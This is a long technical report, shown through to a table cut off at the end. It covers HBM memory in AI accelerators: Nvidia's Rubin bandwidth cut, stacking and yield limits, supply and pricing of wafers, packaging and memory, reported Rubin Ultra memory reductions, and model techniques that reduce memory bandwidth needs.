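Nvidia's June datasheet still listed 22 TB/s, with all values footnoted as preliminary. After the cut in October, a company representative told Wccftech that the earlier figures had been preliminary targets for the architecture. According to the statement as translated in TecStudio's *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (2026), the final figures are what the system can sustain in qualified volume production. Nvidia added that outside benchmarks had always used the production speeds, so their results remain valid.

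That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't identify which part fell short. Nvidia has to advertise a speed that nearly every GPU it ships can reach, with memory from more than one supplier, so a few fast samples aren't enough. Micron had advertised up to 2.8 TB/s per stack, or 10.9 Gb/s per pin, which would have met the old target, but Rubin's final figure is 2.4 TB/s per stack.

Wccftech had earlier reported a rumor that poor base dies from Micron and SK Hynix were making it hard to run Rubin's memory at higher speeds. The rumor fits the size and direction of the change, but nobody has confirmed it. It also doesn't explain why Nvidia cut the speed of NVLink by 17 percent at the same time, since NVLink doesn't pass through the memory stacks.

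The eight-GPU server lost more. Its total bandwidth fell 26 percent, from 176 to 130 TB/s, and its memory fell from 2.3 to 2 TB, possibly because each GPU in this server has seven working stacks. With seven 36 GB stacks per GPU, the server would have 2,016 GB of memory and deliver about 134 TB/s at 9.4 Gb/s. Eight stacks per GPU at JEDEC's 8 Gb/s would deliver 131 TB/s, which is closer to Nvidia's bandwidth figure, but this would explain the lower memory figure only if Nvidia now lists just the memory that software can use. Both explanations are guesses based on rounded totals.

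The change in the main version affects users most when the model is writing its answer. A model that reads 100 GB of weights per token could produce at most 220 tokens a second for one user at 22 TB/s, and 192 at 19.2 TB/s. The final bandwidth is still almost 50 percent above the target Nvidia set in March 2025.

AMD announced nearly the same bandwidth as Nvidia, 19.6 TB/s, for its MI400 series. The announced 432 GB of memory implies 12 stacks at 36 GB each, so each pin needs to run at only 6.4 Gb/s. This design needs more memory and a larger package than Nvidia's, but its slower pins leave more margin if some stacks turn out slow.

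### Space, energy and heat

Adding memory stacks is the simplest way to increase bandwidth, but they have to be close to the processor. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking Down The AI Memory Wall* identifies this need for short connections as a physical limit on how many stacks a processor can have. Each stack needs its own stretch of the processor's edge for the circuits that send and receive its signals.

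The dimensions of the die and the memory stacks explain most of Nvidia's stack counts. An HBM stack is about 11 millimeters wide and a full-size die is 26 by 33 millimeters, so three stacks fit along each 33-millimeter side. The A100 and H100 therefore have six stack positions, though Nvidia sells both with only five in use. The two shorter sides are left for links to other chips.

Joining two dies along their long sides, as in Blackwell, makes a processor of about 33 by 52 millimeters. Four stacks fit along each 52-millimeter side, for a total of eight. Silicon area doubled from the H100 to the B200, but the number of memory positions rose by only a third. Arithmetic units can fill a processor's area, while memory connections have to sit along its edge, and area grows faster than edge length as processors get bigger. This is one of the more basic reasons bandwidth lags behind computing speed.

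Designers can get more bandwidth from the same length of chip edge by packing the wires more densely or running them faster. Faster wires tend to use more energy, because signals get distorted at high speed and the chips at both ends need extra circuits to recover them. Semiconductor Engineering used figures from Rambus, a company that designs memory interfaces, to compare HBM2 with GDDR6, the graphics memory of the time, in systems with 256 GB/s of bandwidth. HBM2 reaches that bandwidth with 1,024 connections at 2 Gb/s each, and GDDR6 with 128 connections at 16 Gb/s each. The GDDR6 interface used 3.5 to 4.5 times as much power as the HBM2 interface and 1.5 to 1.75 times as much area. These figures cover only the processor's side of the connection.

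Energy per bit matters more as bandwidth grows, since memory power is bandwidth multiplied by energy per bit. Patel and Singh's figures for older off-chip memory work out to at least 20 picojoules per bit. Rubin moves up to 154 trillion bits a second, which at 20 picojoules per bit would take about 3,100 watts, more than the GPU's entire power limit. HBM is far more efficient, but it has to keep improving. Bandwidth rose 26-fold from the P100 to Rubin, while the GPU's power limit rose six- to eightfold. To keep memory's share of the power constant, engineers had to cut the energy per bit to between a quarter and a third of its earlier level. Otherwise, faster memory would leave less power for arithmetic.

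The energy ends up as heat, which is hard to remove because the cooler is on top of the stack and heat from the base die has to pass through every memory die to reach it. Heat also affects how well DRAM works. Each cell stores a bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the chip has to read and restore it as often as every 32 milliseconds. According to Patel and colleagues, this refreshing can take more than 10 percent of a DRAM chip's power. Hotter cells leak faster and need more frequent refreshing, which uses more power and leaves less time for delivering data. Heat therefore limits both pin speed and the number of dies in a stack.

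### Taller stacks and smaller cells

Capacity and bandwidth can change separately. The B300 has more memory than the B200 mainly because its stacks have 12 dies instead of eight, a change that left bandwidth about the same. With Rubin, Nvidia kept the capacity and raised only the bandwidth. The gain was about 2.8-fold in a SemiAnalysis comparison from before the October cut, and is now a little under 2.5-fold.

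Stack height mostly limits capacity, because a taller stack doesn't have more connections to the processor. In HBM3E, four dies with 256 connections each use all 1,024 available connections, and a stack of eight or 12 dies shares the same 1,024 among more memory.

The 18-fold rise in capacity from the P100 to Rubin divides neatly:

| | P100 | Rubin | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacks | 4 | 8 | 2 times |
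| Dies per stack | 4 | 12 | 3 times |
| Capacity per die | 1 GB | 3 GB | 3 times |
| Total | 16 GB | 288 GB | 18 times |

It is hard to fit many more memory dies into a stack. JEDEC allows HBM4 stacks to be up to about 775 micrometers tall, roughly the thickness of an unground wafer. That leaves an average of 60 micrometers for each die and the joint next to it in a stack with 12 memory dies and a base die, or 46 micrometers with 16 memory dies. Thinner dies bend and crack more easily, and the solder bumps take up part of the height.

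Hybrid bonding would save that space. Manufacturers polish two dies extremely flat and join their copper contacts directly, without solder. This makes the stack thinner and helps it conduct heat. The contacts can also be closer together, which could eventually help bandwidth. But the surfaces have to be so clean that a single speck of dust can spoil a joint. JEDEC allowed taller stacks for HBM4 than for HBM3, which let manufacturers keep using solder for longer.

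Small failure rates matter because they compound across a stack. If each joint has a 99 percent chance of working, and one bad joint ruins the stack, 89 percent of 12-die stacks will work (0.99¹²) and 85 percent of 16-die stacks. At 97 percent per joint, the figures fall to 69 and 61 percent. These per-joint rates are hypothetical because manufacturers keep the real ones secret, but they illustrate why a new bonding process has to be nearly perfect before it is worth using. Even established methods can be difficult. In 2024, Patel and colleagues reported that SK Hynix was making HBM3E successfully while Samsung had very low yields, and they attributed Samsung's problems partly to its DRAM design and older manufacturing process.

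The amount of memory on each die depends largely on the size of the DRAM cell, which is shrinking much more slowly than it used to. For much of the 20th century, DRAM density doubled every 18 months, growing about 100-fold per decade. Patel and colleagues found that it had only doubled in the most recent decade, a rate of 7 percent a year, while logic density was still growing 30 to 40 percent every two years. The capacity of an HBM die tripled from 1 GB in the P100 to 3 GB in Rubin, presumably in part because the dies got larger.

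The difficulty comes from the design of the memory cell, which consists of a transistor and a capacitor that holds about 40,000 electrons when full. Engineers have made the capacitors narrower by making them taller, and they are now around 1,000 nanometers tall but only tens of nanometers wide. Manufacturers have to etch billions of deep, straight holes for them and coat the walls with several flawless layers a few nanometers thick.

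Reading the cell is also hard. The capacitor empties into a long wire that it shares with many other cells. The wire can store about five times as much charge at the same voltage, so the signal that reaches the amplifier at the end is very faint. A smaller capacitor would make the signal even fainter and so require a more sensitive amplifier, but the amplifiers have to shrink along with the cells, which makes them less sensitive.

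Memory makers can make one more large reduction in cell area while keeping the cells in a single layer. Engineers measure this area in units of F², where F is the width of the narrowest line they can make. DRAM cells have taken up 6F² since 2007. Standing the transistor upright under the capacitor would reduce this to 4F², the minimum for a grid in which each line and the gap beside it are both F wide (2F × 2F). In theory, that would fit 50 percent more cells in the same area, although Patel and colleagues put the ideal gain at only 30 percent and expect less in practice, because cell layout isn't the only limit on density. After that, manufacturers would have to make the lines narrower or build cells in several layers, which requires a fundamentally different process.

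None of this directly stops bandwidth from growing. The circuits around the cells and in the base die largely determine pin speed, and a chip can read more cells in parallel to keep up with faster pins. But the extra wires and circuits take up die area that could have held more cells, so designers give up some capacity to gain bandwidth. Shortages can also limit capacity, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* suggests.

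### Nvidia's custom base die

In August 2026 Nvidia announced NVHBM, a version of HBM with a base die that Nvidia designed itself. With ordinary HBM, the processor contains the memory controller, the circuit that schedules reads and writes. NVHBM moves the controller into the base die, leaving only a smaller interface on the processor. Memory companies will still make the stacks.

Patrizio (2026), in *Nvidia unveils alternative high bandwidth technology to bolster AI cards*, lists what Nvidia claims in comparison with standard HBM4E:

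- up to 30 percent more bandwidth
- up to 15 percent less power for the memory
- up to 67 percent less processor area for the memory interface and its supporting circuits
- up to 25 percent more area for computing on the processor die

The design is meant to ease the shortage of space along the processor's edge. A smaller interface could leave room for more arithmetic units, memory connections or links to other chips. But the design puts the controller's heat underneath the memory, where it is harder to remove, so the promised power saving would help limit temperature as well as electricity bills.

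Judging by Nvidia's figures, HBM uses roughly a fifth of an accelerator's power. In a technical post, Nvidia estimates that the 15 percent saving would allow up to 15,000 more accelerators in a one-gigawatt data center, at 2,000 watts each. If accelerators used all the site's electricity, it could power 500,000 of them. Adding 15,000 is a 3 percent increase, which requires each accelerator to use about 58 watts less. If 58 watts is 15 percent of the memory's power, HBM uses about 390 of the 2,000 watts.

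In the same post, Nvidia claims that NVHBM and NVLink Fusion, its program for connecting other companies' chips to NVLink, together raise overall performance per accelerator by 30 percent. Work limited only by memory bandwidth would gain that much from the added bandwidth alone, so the claim doesn't show how much the extra silicon area and power contribute.

*NVHBM is not a memory revolution* (Weng, 2026) describes the design as an extension of the custom HBM that other companies were already developing, and as a way for Nvidia to gain influence over its customers' own chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia custom 'NVHBM' promises 30% higher bandwidth* stresses that NVHBM doesn't replace standard HBM, since Nvidia offers it only to NVLink Fusion partners.

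The claims are also hard to check because Nvidia chose HBM4E for comparison, and that memory is not yet on sale. Nvidia named Amazon's chip design unit, Annapurna Labs, as the first partner, but according to TechRadar, Amazon hasn't said which chip will use NVHBM.

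## What decides when a generation ships and how much memory it carries?

Nvidia sets its release dates years in advance, and income from AI has let it plan a new accelerator every year instead of every two years. How much memory each one carries depends more on three memory makers, which need years to expand production. When supply has fallen short of the plan, Nvidia has tended to keep the date and change the specification.

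### From two years to one

Between 2016 and 2024, Nvidia introduced five new designs for large servers: Pascal (the P100), Volta (V100), Ampere (A100), Hopper (H100) and Blackwell (B200). The gaps between them were one, three, two and two years. In May 2024, chief executive Jensen Huang told investors that the company was now on a "one-year rhythm". The first dates came in June, when *Nvidia says next-gen AI platform Rubin to come in 2026* (King and Savov, 2024) reported that an upgraded Blackwell would come in 2025 and Rubin in 2026.

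New designs still arrive every two years. Blackwell came in 2024 and Rubin in 2026, and the B300 in between is a modified Blackwell. Nvidia had also released upgrades like this before Huang's announcement, so the yearly schedule partly committed it to something it was already doing. In late 2020 it doubled the A100's memory without changing the name, and the H200 of 2023 was a Hopper with better memory.

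The B300 shows that an in-between release can improve memory capacity but not bandwidth. Epoch AI lists 192 GB of memory for the B200, while Nvidia's specification lists 180 GB. The B300's taller stacks raised capacity to 288 GB, but bandwidth stayed at about 8 TB/s.

Memory makers could supply taller stacks by 2025, and using them required little change to the processor. A large increase in bandwidth would have required HBM4, whose wider connection needs a processor designed for it. Nvidia had been able to raise bandwidth in the H200 without a new processor because faster memory was available and the Hopper package had a spare stack position.

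### What a yearly schedule requires

A large accelerator generally takes three or four years to develop. Architects simulate possible designs, engineers describe the circuits in code and test them, and others work out where billions of transistors and wires will go. TSMC then needs months to make the first wafers. If those have a fault, engineers may have to change the masks, the stencils that print each layer, and wait for new wafers. According to Epoch AI, for example, Blackwell's new type of packaging had low yields at first, and a mask change solved the problem only in late 2024.

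More money can't shorten this process by much, but it can pay for several projects at once. The number of projects under way is roughly the development time divided by the time between releases. A company that takes four years to develop a chip and releases one every two years has two under way. With yearly releases it has four, though upgrades such as the B300 take much less work than a new design. On the same assumption about development time, work on Rubin began in 2022 or 2023, before Huang announced the new schedule.

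Nvidia can easily afford the extra teams. According to its annual accounts, it spent $2.8 billion on research and development in fiscal 2020 and $12.9 billion in fiscal 2025. For the quarter that ended in October 2026, it reported total operating expenses, including research, of $9.2 billion, up 57 percent from a year earlier. Revenue rose 103 percent to $115.8 billion, so operating expenses fell from 10 to 8 percent of revenue.

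Competition gives Nvidia a reason to spend the money. AMD announced a yearly schedule in June 2024, the same week Huang gave his dates. Google and Amazon, which both buy Nvidia's GPUs, released new chips of their own in late 2025. A long gap between Nvidia generations would give them more time to catch up. But demand, income and competition all increased at about the same time, so the timing of the change doesn't show which mattered most.

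Releasing a new accelerator every year doesn't guarantee that customers will want it. AMD's MI325X, mainly a memory upgrade of an earlier chip, sold less well than expected, according to Epoch AI.

A yearly schedule also forces designers to rely on parts that don't exist yet. Huang announced in June 2024 that Rubin would use HBM4, although JEDEC didn't publish the HBM4 standard until 2025. If such a part turns out slower or scarcer than expected, the company has to delay the product or lower its specification. Nvidia lowered Rubin's bandwidth in October 2026, shortly before reporting the product's first sales.

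### Announced and actual dates

Nvidia has met the two yearly deadlines that have passed, though only late in the year with Rubin.

| Product | Nvidia's date | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 2025 | On sale in 2025, and 63% of Nvidia's unit sales by the last quarter |
| Rubin | 2026 | First sales between August and October 2026 |
| Rubin Ultra | Second half of 2027 | Conflicting reports about a delay to its rack |
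| Feynman | 2028 | Not due yet |

Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July 2026, then took in about $20 billion from Vera Rubin systems in the following three months, according to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. That was nearly a fifth of the company's data-center revenue for the quarter. Because a generation can go from no sales to being a major product within a quarter, trends based on a single year of sales are unreliable.

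Rubin Ultra, an enlarged Rubin, depends on a new rack called Kyber as well as new chips. SemiAnalysis reported in 2026 that the rack had been delayed to 2028. When Tom's Hardware asked about this, Nvidia replied, "Our roadmap is intact." *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) notes that Huang had resigned before the November results. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said then that the roadmap was "on track". Both statements are too general to rule out a delay to one rack.

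At least one related product has slipped. Nvidia had planned to release Rubin CPX, a chip for reading long prompts, at the end of 2026 with cheaper graphics memory, but it is now due in early 2027 with HBM4, according to Schilling in *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7*. The change increases Nvidia's need for HBM, so the company has not been economizing on it in every product.

### Wafers, packaging and memory

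Once a design is ready, the number of accelerators Nvidia can ship depends mainly on the supply of advanced logic wafers, HBM and packaging capacity. TSMC makes the processor dies on the wafers, which are silicon discs that it cuts into chips. Memory makers supply the HBM, and TSMC joins it to the dies in a packaging process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate).

None of these companies publishes how much of its output goes into AI chips, so Epoch AI estimated the share for 2024 and 2025. For each input, it divided the amount used in Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon accelerators by the amount produced worldwide.

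To estimate use, Epoch AI started with the number of chips sold and added chips that companies had made but not sold. It then moved the figures back in time, because suppliers finish the parts before the accelerator goes on sale. The assumed gap is about ten weeks for logic wafers and eight for packaging and HBM. The last step is to calculate how much of each input a chip needs. For logic, the formula is:

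wafers = accelerators ÷ (accelerators' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

Yield is the fraction of manufactured units that work. Low packaging yield also wastes expensive logic and memory chips, because a failed package usually ruins the chips inside it.

By a rough calculation, a million B200 GPUs would take about 53,000 wafers. About 60 dies of the maximum size fit on a standard 300-millimeter wafer. If 70 percent of them work, that leaves 42 dies, enough for 21 GPUs at two dies each. With a packaging yield of 90 percent, about 19 of those GPUs reach customers. Nvidia sold roughly a million GPUs in the third quarter of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the world produced 640,000 wafers of this process family in the last quarter of that year, so Nvidia would need about 8 percent of them to make a million B200s.

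Total supply is harder to estimate, and Epoch AI used a different method for each input. For logic wafers, it divided TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer. TSMC earned $8.0 billion from 3-nanometer wafers in the last quarter of 2025. At $20,000 each, that is 400,000 wafers, or about 445,000 worldwide if TSMC has 90 percent of the market. For packaging, Epoch AI drew a straight line between analysts' estimates of capacity at the end of each year. For HBM, it divided a memory maker's HBM revenue by that company's estimated market share, and checked the results against published annual totals of $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025.

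| Input | Spending by the four designers, 2024 | Spending, 2025 | Their share of world supply, 2025 | Nvidia's share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion | about 10% | 7% |
| CoWoS packaging | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion | about 87% | 59% |
| HBM | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion | about 90% | 69% |

AI chips used only a small share of advanced logic capacity, so TSMC could make many more of them by shifting a little capacity from phone and computer chips. Apple alone probably used more wafers from the 3-nanometer family than all four designers combined. AI chips already used nearly all packaging and HBM capacity, so little of either could be shifted from other products. These figures predate Rubin, which moved Nvidia's main product to the 3-nanometer process, so competition for logic wafers has probably increased since.

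The tightest supply constraint changed during the two years. The four designers used 98 percent of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 percent in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded capacity faster than demand grew, and the four designers' share fell to about 85 percent. Analysts put capacity at 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000–75,000 two years later.

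Larger packages used up some of that increase. Blackwell's two dies and eight memory stacks cover about 52 by 55 millimeters, compared with 33 by 48 for an H100 and its stacks. By area, a packaging wafer holds a little over half as many Blackwells as H100s.

HBM became scarcer as packaging became easier to get. The four designers' share of the HBM market was between 64 and 68 percent throughout 2024 and reached 97 percent at the end of 2025. Nvidia's purchases almost tripled in a year while the market doubled. One reason was that a B300 has 3.6 times as much memory as an H100.

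Trade policy also affected the supply of HBM. In December 2024 the US restricted HBM exports to China, which left more for American companies. Chinese buyers had stocked up beforehand. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Samsung sent them about 7 million stacks that month, worth perhaps $1.3 to $1.7 billion. So not all of the one-third of HBM that the American designers didn't use in 2024 was spare.

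Export rules also tied up memory in chips that Nvidia couldn't sell. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, which it probably meant for China. At 141 GB each, they hold as much memory as 340,000 B300s.

Outside estimates support the annual shares. TrendForce, a market research firm, put Nvidia's share of HBM spending in 2025 at 68 percent, close to Epoch AI's 69, though the two may rely on some of the same reports. The quarterly figures are less reliable, and the 97 percent for late 2025 depends heavily on how much of Nvidia's year-end inventory Epoch AI assigned to that quarter.

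### Why HBM supply grows slowly

HBM uses much more silicon per bit than ordinary memory, because its dies are about twice the size for the same capacity and some good dies end up in failed stacks. In the hypothetical examples above, 69 to 89 percent of 12-die stacks work, so each usable bit would take 2.3 to 2.9 times as much wafer area as a bit of ordinary memory. Micron told investors in 2024 that HBM3E needs about three times as many wafers as standard memory for the same number of bits.

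At that ratio, a memory maker that moves 10 percent of its wafers to HBM makes 10 percent less ordinary memory and gains HBM bits equal to only about 3 percent of its previous output, so total output falls by nearly 7 percent. Companies make this shift because HBM is more profitable. SK Hynix has moved furthest toward HBM and has seen its margins rise, according to *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

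The alternative is to build more factories. Memory makers can't get much more out of the ones they already have, because DRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking. A new factory takes at least two years to build and equip, according to CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, and then has to reach good yields. CSIS expects SK Hynix's planned factories to bring little relief before late 2027. Supply Chain Connect's *AI Boom Drives a Memory Shortage* gives 2027 to 2028 for Micron's.

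Memory makers also have reason to be careful about adding capacity. Memory prices have repeatedly collapsed after periods of heavy investment, and a plant ordered during a shortage may open after the shortage has ended. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) raises the risk of overcapacity this time too. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM, so each company's caution has a large effect on total supply.

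Large buyers try to reduce that risk by committing to purchases early. Shilov reports that Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion by November 2026, although the total covers far more than memory. Nvidia has also agreed to a $500 billion partnership with SK Group, SK Hynix's parent, according to *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토* (권, 2026). The two companies will jointly develop several versions of HBM4 and HBM4E, and SK Hynix plans to double its memory capacity over five years.

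Doubling in five years means growing only 15 percent a year. TrendForce expects the number of HBM bits shipped to rise 50 to 60 percent in 2027 and still fall short of demand. If the other makers expand at a rate similar to SK Hynix's, much of the increase in HBM will have to come from wafers that would otherwise have been used for ordinary memory.

The market research firm IDC reported in 2026 that prices for ordinary memory (DRAM) had risen two- to threefold. HBM prices are less public because buyers negotiate them in long contracts. Epoch AI valued the older HBM2e that China bought in late 2024 at $12 to $15 per gigabyte. At that price, the 288 GB in a B300 would cost $3,500 to $4,300, or 8 to 10 percent of the GPU's estimated $43,000 selling price. The B300 uses newer HBM3E, which probably costs more.

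At those prices, Nvidia would have little reason to save money on memory. It would have more reason if HBM prices rose with the rest of the memory market. A two- to threefold increase would raise the cost to between $7,000 and $13,000, or 16 to 30 percent of the same selling price. TrendForce says the industry expects HBM prices to rise sharply in 2027 but doesn't give a figure.

### Rubin Ultra's memory

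Nvidia first described Rubin Ultra in March 2025 as having 1 TB of HBM4E, three and a half times as much as Rubin. At its GTC conference a year later, it showed a tray with four compute dies and 1 TB of memory. Nvidia has announced no other memory capacity for the product.

In early August 2026, The Information reported that Nvidia was testing smaller versions. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of the report, some had 192 or 256 GB of memory, some used HBM4 instead of HBM4E, and some had fewer than the 16 stacks Nvidia had announced. 권 adds that Nvidia had tested at least three samples in recent weeks and hadn't settled the final specification or the price. The 192 GB and 256 GB versions would have 33 and 11 percent less memory, respectively, than the Rubin that Nvidia was already producing.

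TrendForce gave a similar account that month, which 华尔街见闻 republished in Chinese as *机构：英伟达评估下调Rubin Ultra HBM配置，或将不限于12Hi HBM4E*. TrendForce said Nvidia had planned until the middle of 2026 to use HBM4E in stacks of 12 dies, then began to consider three alternatives: HBM4E with eight dies, HBM4 with 12 and HBM4 with eight. It said Nvidia did so because DRAM will remain short in 2027, which limits the wafers available for HBM, and because memory makers may not get 12-die HBM4E through testing and into efficient production in time.

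By September the reports were more definite. Wang (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*, described a move to stacks of eight dies. Nvidia has confirmed neither the tests nor the move, and it did not mention memory when it said the roadmap was intact. Analysts and journalists broadly agree, but they may have spoken to the same people at the same suppliers, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it appears.

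Part of the drop from 1 TB to 192 GB may also come from a change in the number of compute dies per GPU. The 1 TB was for four dies, or 256 GB per die. HWCooling has reported that Nvidia cancelled the four-die design. If the smaller versions have two dies, 192 GB is 96 GB per die, a cut of 63 percent per die compared with 81 percent per GPU. Rubin has 144 GB per die.

Both reported capacities fit a two-die GPU with eight stacks of eight memory dies. The eight stacks hold 192 GB in total with the 3 GB dies that Rubin uses, or 256 GB with 4 GB dies. The table extends this calculation to all four options on TrendForce's list, assuming eight stacks, 2,048 connections per stack, 4 GB dies for HBM4E and 3 GB dies for HBM4. The bandwidths use TrendForce's expected pin speeds of 14 to 16 Gb/s for HBM4E and 11 to 12 Gb/s for an improved HBM4.

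| Memory | Dies per stack | Memory dies per GPU | Capacity | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4E | 12 | 96 | 384 GB | 29–33 TB/s |
| HBM4E | 8 | 64 | 256 GB | 29–33 TB/s |
| HBM4 | 12 | 96 | 288 GB | 23–25 TB/s |
| HBM4 | 8 | 64 | 192 GB | 23–25 TB/s |

Using eight-die stacks instead of 12-die stacks saves a third of the memory dies without reducing bandwidth. The shorter stacks are also easier to make. If each joint has a 97 percent chance of working, 78 percent of eight-die stacks work, compared with 69 percent of 12-die stacks. Going back to HBM4 would hurt performance more when running language models, because bandwidth would be only 17 to 28 percent higher than Rubin's 19.2 TB/s, instead of 49 to 71 percent higher.

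SemiAnalysis interprets the shorter stacks as a choice that suits the work these chips now do. It argues, according to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达Rubin Ultra缩水，SemiAnalysis：瓶颈在于每单位带宽成本，而非每单位容量成本*, that the cost of bandwidth limits running AI models more than the cost of capacity does. With four fewer dies in each stack, a buyer gets the same bandwidth for less money. TrendForce likewise says Nvidia's first aim for Rubin Ultra is faster memory connections and its second is to ship more GPUs.

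The argument is sound for models that fit in memory, but large models and large batches also need capacity. DeepSeek R1's 671 GB of weights fit on three GPUs with 288 GB each but need four with 192 GB, before counting any key-value cache. Li (2026), in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs*, points out that cloud companies might have to reconsider how many GPUs they need for large models. The original plan for 1 TB also suggests that Nvidia valued capacity highly when it expected to get it, so scarcity explains the timing more convincingly than a change in customers' needs.

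### The shortage beyond accelerators

Besides HBM, each Vera Rubin board has modules of low-power memory, the kind used in phones, for its central processor. TrendForce reports that Nvidia has decided to halve the capacity of these modules because it expects that memory to be scarce through 2027. Cloud companies and server makers have been choosing smaller memory modules since early 2026, and some cloud companies are considering less HBM for their next custom chips. If that is right, the shortage is affecting designs across the industry.

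*Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More* (Faisal, 2026) cites a December 2026 IDC estimate that multiyear supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of the world's capacity for DRAM and flash storage. This figure is broader than Epoch AI's because it covers ordinary memory and storage as well as HBM, and some of the supply agreements may have little to do with AI.

Phone and computer buyers are getting less as a result. IDC expects smartphone shipments to fall 14 percent in 2026 and another 12.6 percent in 2027, to 953 million. It also expects the average phone to cost $682 in 2027, up 16.5 percent (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). For PCs, Faisal gives declines of 13.9 and 11.2 percent, with no relief expected until late 2028.

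These forecasts have changed quickly. In August, Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026) forecast a steeper fall for the year in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*. Even the milder December figures indicate an unusually severe shortage. Making fewer phones and PCs will free some memory for data centers, but that won't quickly become HBM because stacking and testing need their own equipment.

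If the industry has 50 to 60 percent more HBM in 2027, as TrendForce forecasts, it could ship 50 to 60 percent more accelerators with the same amount of memory in each. With a third less memory in each, it could ship 2.25 to 2.4 times as many as before. So the demand that funds a new accelerator every year also gives Nvidia a reason to put less memory in each one, as long as memory makers can't meet that demand.

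## How are chips and models being redesigned to need less memory bandwidth?

AI developers have changed their models to read fewer bytes per token, and chip companies have found ways to deliver data without relying on a single chip's HBM. Some of these changes save a factor of ten or more. But designers of text-generation chips have kept raising HBM bandwidth. Several of the savings shrink when many users share a chip, and longer texts and heavier use can use up the rest.

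### Fewer bytes per token

The baseline is the earlier example, a model with 100 billion 8-bit weights on a chip with 8 TB/s of bandwidth. The table shows how three techniques would change its maximum speed for one user with a short text.

| Technique | Memory read per token | Maximum tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 GB | 80 |
| 4-bit weights (4.5 bits with scale factors) | 56 GB | about 140 |
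| Mixture of experts, using 28% of the weights | 28 GB | about 290 |
| Speculative decoding, 3.4 tokens per pass | 32 GB | about 250 |

Storing weights in fewer bits is the simplest of these. Patel and Singh describe two methods, GPTQ and AWQ, that cut a trained model's weights to three or four bits each with little loss of accuracy. GPTQ compensates for rounding errors as it goes and can process a 175-billion-weight model in a few GPU-hours. AWQ protects the small share of weights that matter most. The chip can expand the weights after reading them, so smaller weights save bandwidth even on hardware without 4-bit arithmetic.

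Activations, the numbers that pass between layers, are harder to store in fewer bits. In models with more than about 6.7 billion weights, a few activations are often 100 times larger than the rest, and a scale coarse enough to include them rounds the small ones to zero.

Storing weights in fewer bits doesn't shrink the key-value cache. Developers have reduced the cache mainly by letting attention heads share keys and values. In the original design, every head stores its own. Grouped-query attention has each group of heads share one set, with little loss of quality. Llama 2 7B, whose heads don't share, needs 68.7 GB of cache for 131,072 tokens. Llama 3 8B, a slightly larger model with grouped-query attention, needs 17.2 GB.

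Multi-head latent attention, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced with DeepSeek-V2, goes further by storing one compressed list of numbers per token that all the heads share. Patel and Singh put the saving at roughly tenfold compared with unshared heads, though it can be larger. DeepSeek-V3 stores 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers, which comes to 9.2 GB in FP16 for 131,072 tokens. Llama 3 70B needs 42.9 GB for the same number of tokens, although it has about a tenth as many weights.

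At that length, Llama 3 70B's cache limited the chip in the example to about 186 tokens a second in total, however many users it served. With DeepSeek-V3's cache, the limit would be about 870. If Llama 3 70B's attention heads did not share keys and values, its cache would be eight times as large and the limit would be 23.

DeepSeek's method also makes attention less dependent on bandwidth. All 128 heads use the same stored numbers, so the chip does about 240 operations for each byte it reads, compared with 8 in Llama 3 70B. That is close to the number of FP16 operations recent Nvidia GPUs can do in the time they take to read a byte, so faster memory helps only if arithmetic gets faster too.

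Mixture-of-experts models also save bandwidth by using only some of their weights for each token. Mixtral 8×7B, for example, uses 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion weights per token. In FP16 it takes up 93 GB of memory but reads only about 26 GB per token.

Batching reduces the bandwidth savings of mixture-of-experts models because different requests need different experts. Mixtral uses two of its eight experts for each token in each layer. If requests chose experts at random, a batch of four would need 68 percent of them on average, and a batch of 16 would need 99 percent. A busy service therefore saves mostly arithmetic and still needs enough memory to hold every expert.

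Speculative decoding produces several tokens from one read of the weights. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, much as it would read a prompt. It keeps the guesses up to the first wrong one and then adds a token of its own, so quality doesn't suffer. If each guess has a probability *a* of passing and the draft model makes *k* guesses, the average yield is:

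tokens per pass = (1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

If a draft model guesses four tokens and each guess has an 80 percent chance of being correct, each pass of the main model yields 3.4 tokens on average. A draft model with 2 billion 8-bit weights would read 8 GB to make the four guesses. The main model reads another 100 GB to check them, so the chip reads 108 GB in total, or 32 GB per token.

Speculative decoding requires extra arithmetic because the large model has to process five positions per request, including any it discards. In the worked example, arithmetic would become the limit at about 56 requests instead of 280. The technique therefore suits services with few simultaneous users per chip and can slow down heavily loaded chips.

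### Chips for different kinds of work

Designers can also choose how much arithmetic a chip can do for each byte of bandwidth. The last column of the next table applies Erdil's break-even formula to five designs. It gives the number of tokens that must share each read of the weights before arithmetic takes as long as reading. The calculation assumes 8-bit weights for the Groq chip and 4-bit weights for the others.

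| Chip | Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | Peak dense speed | Break-even tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
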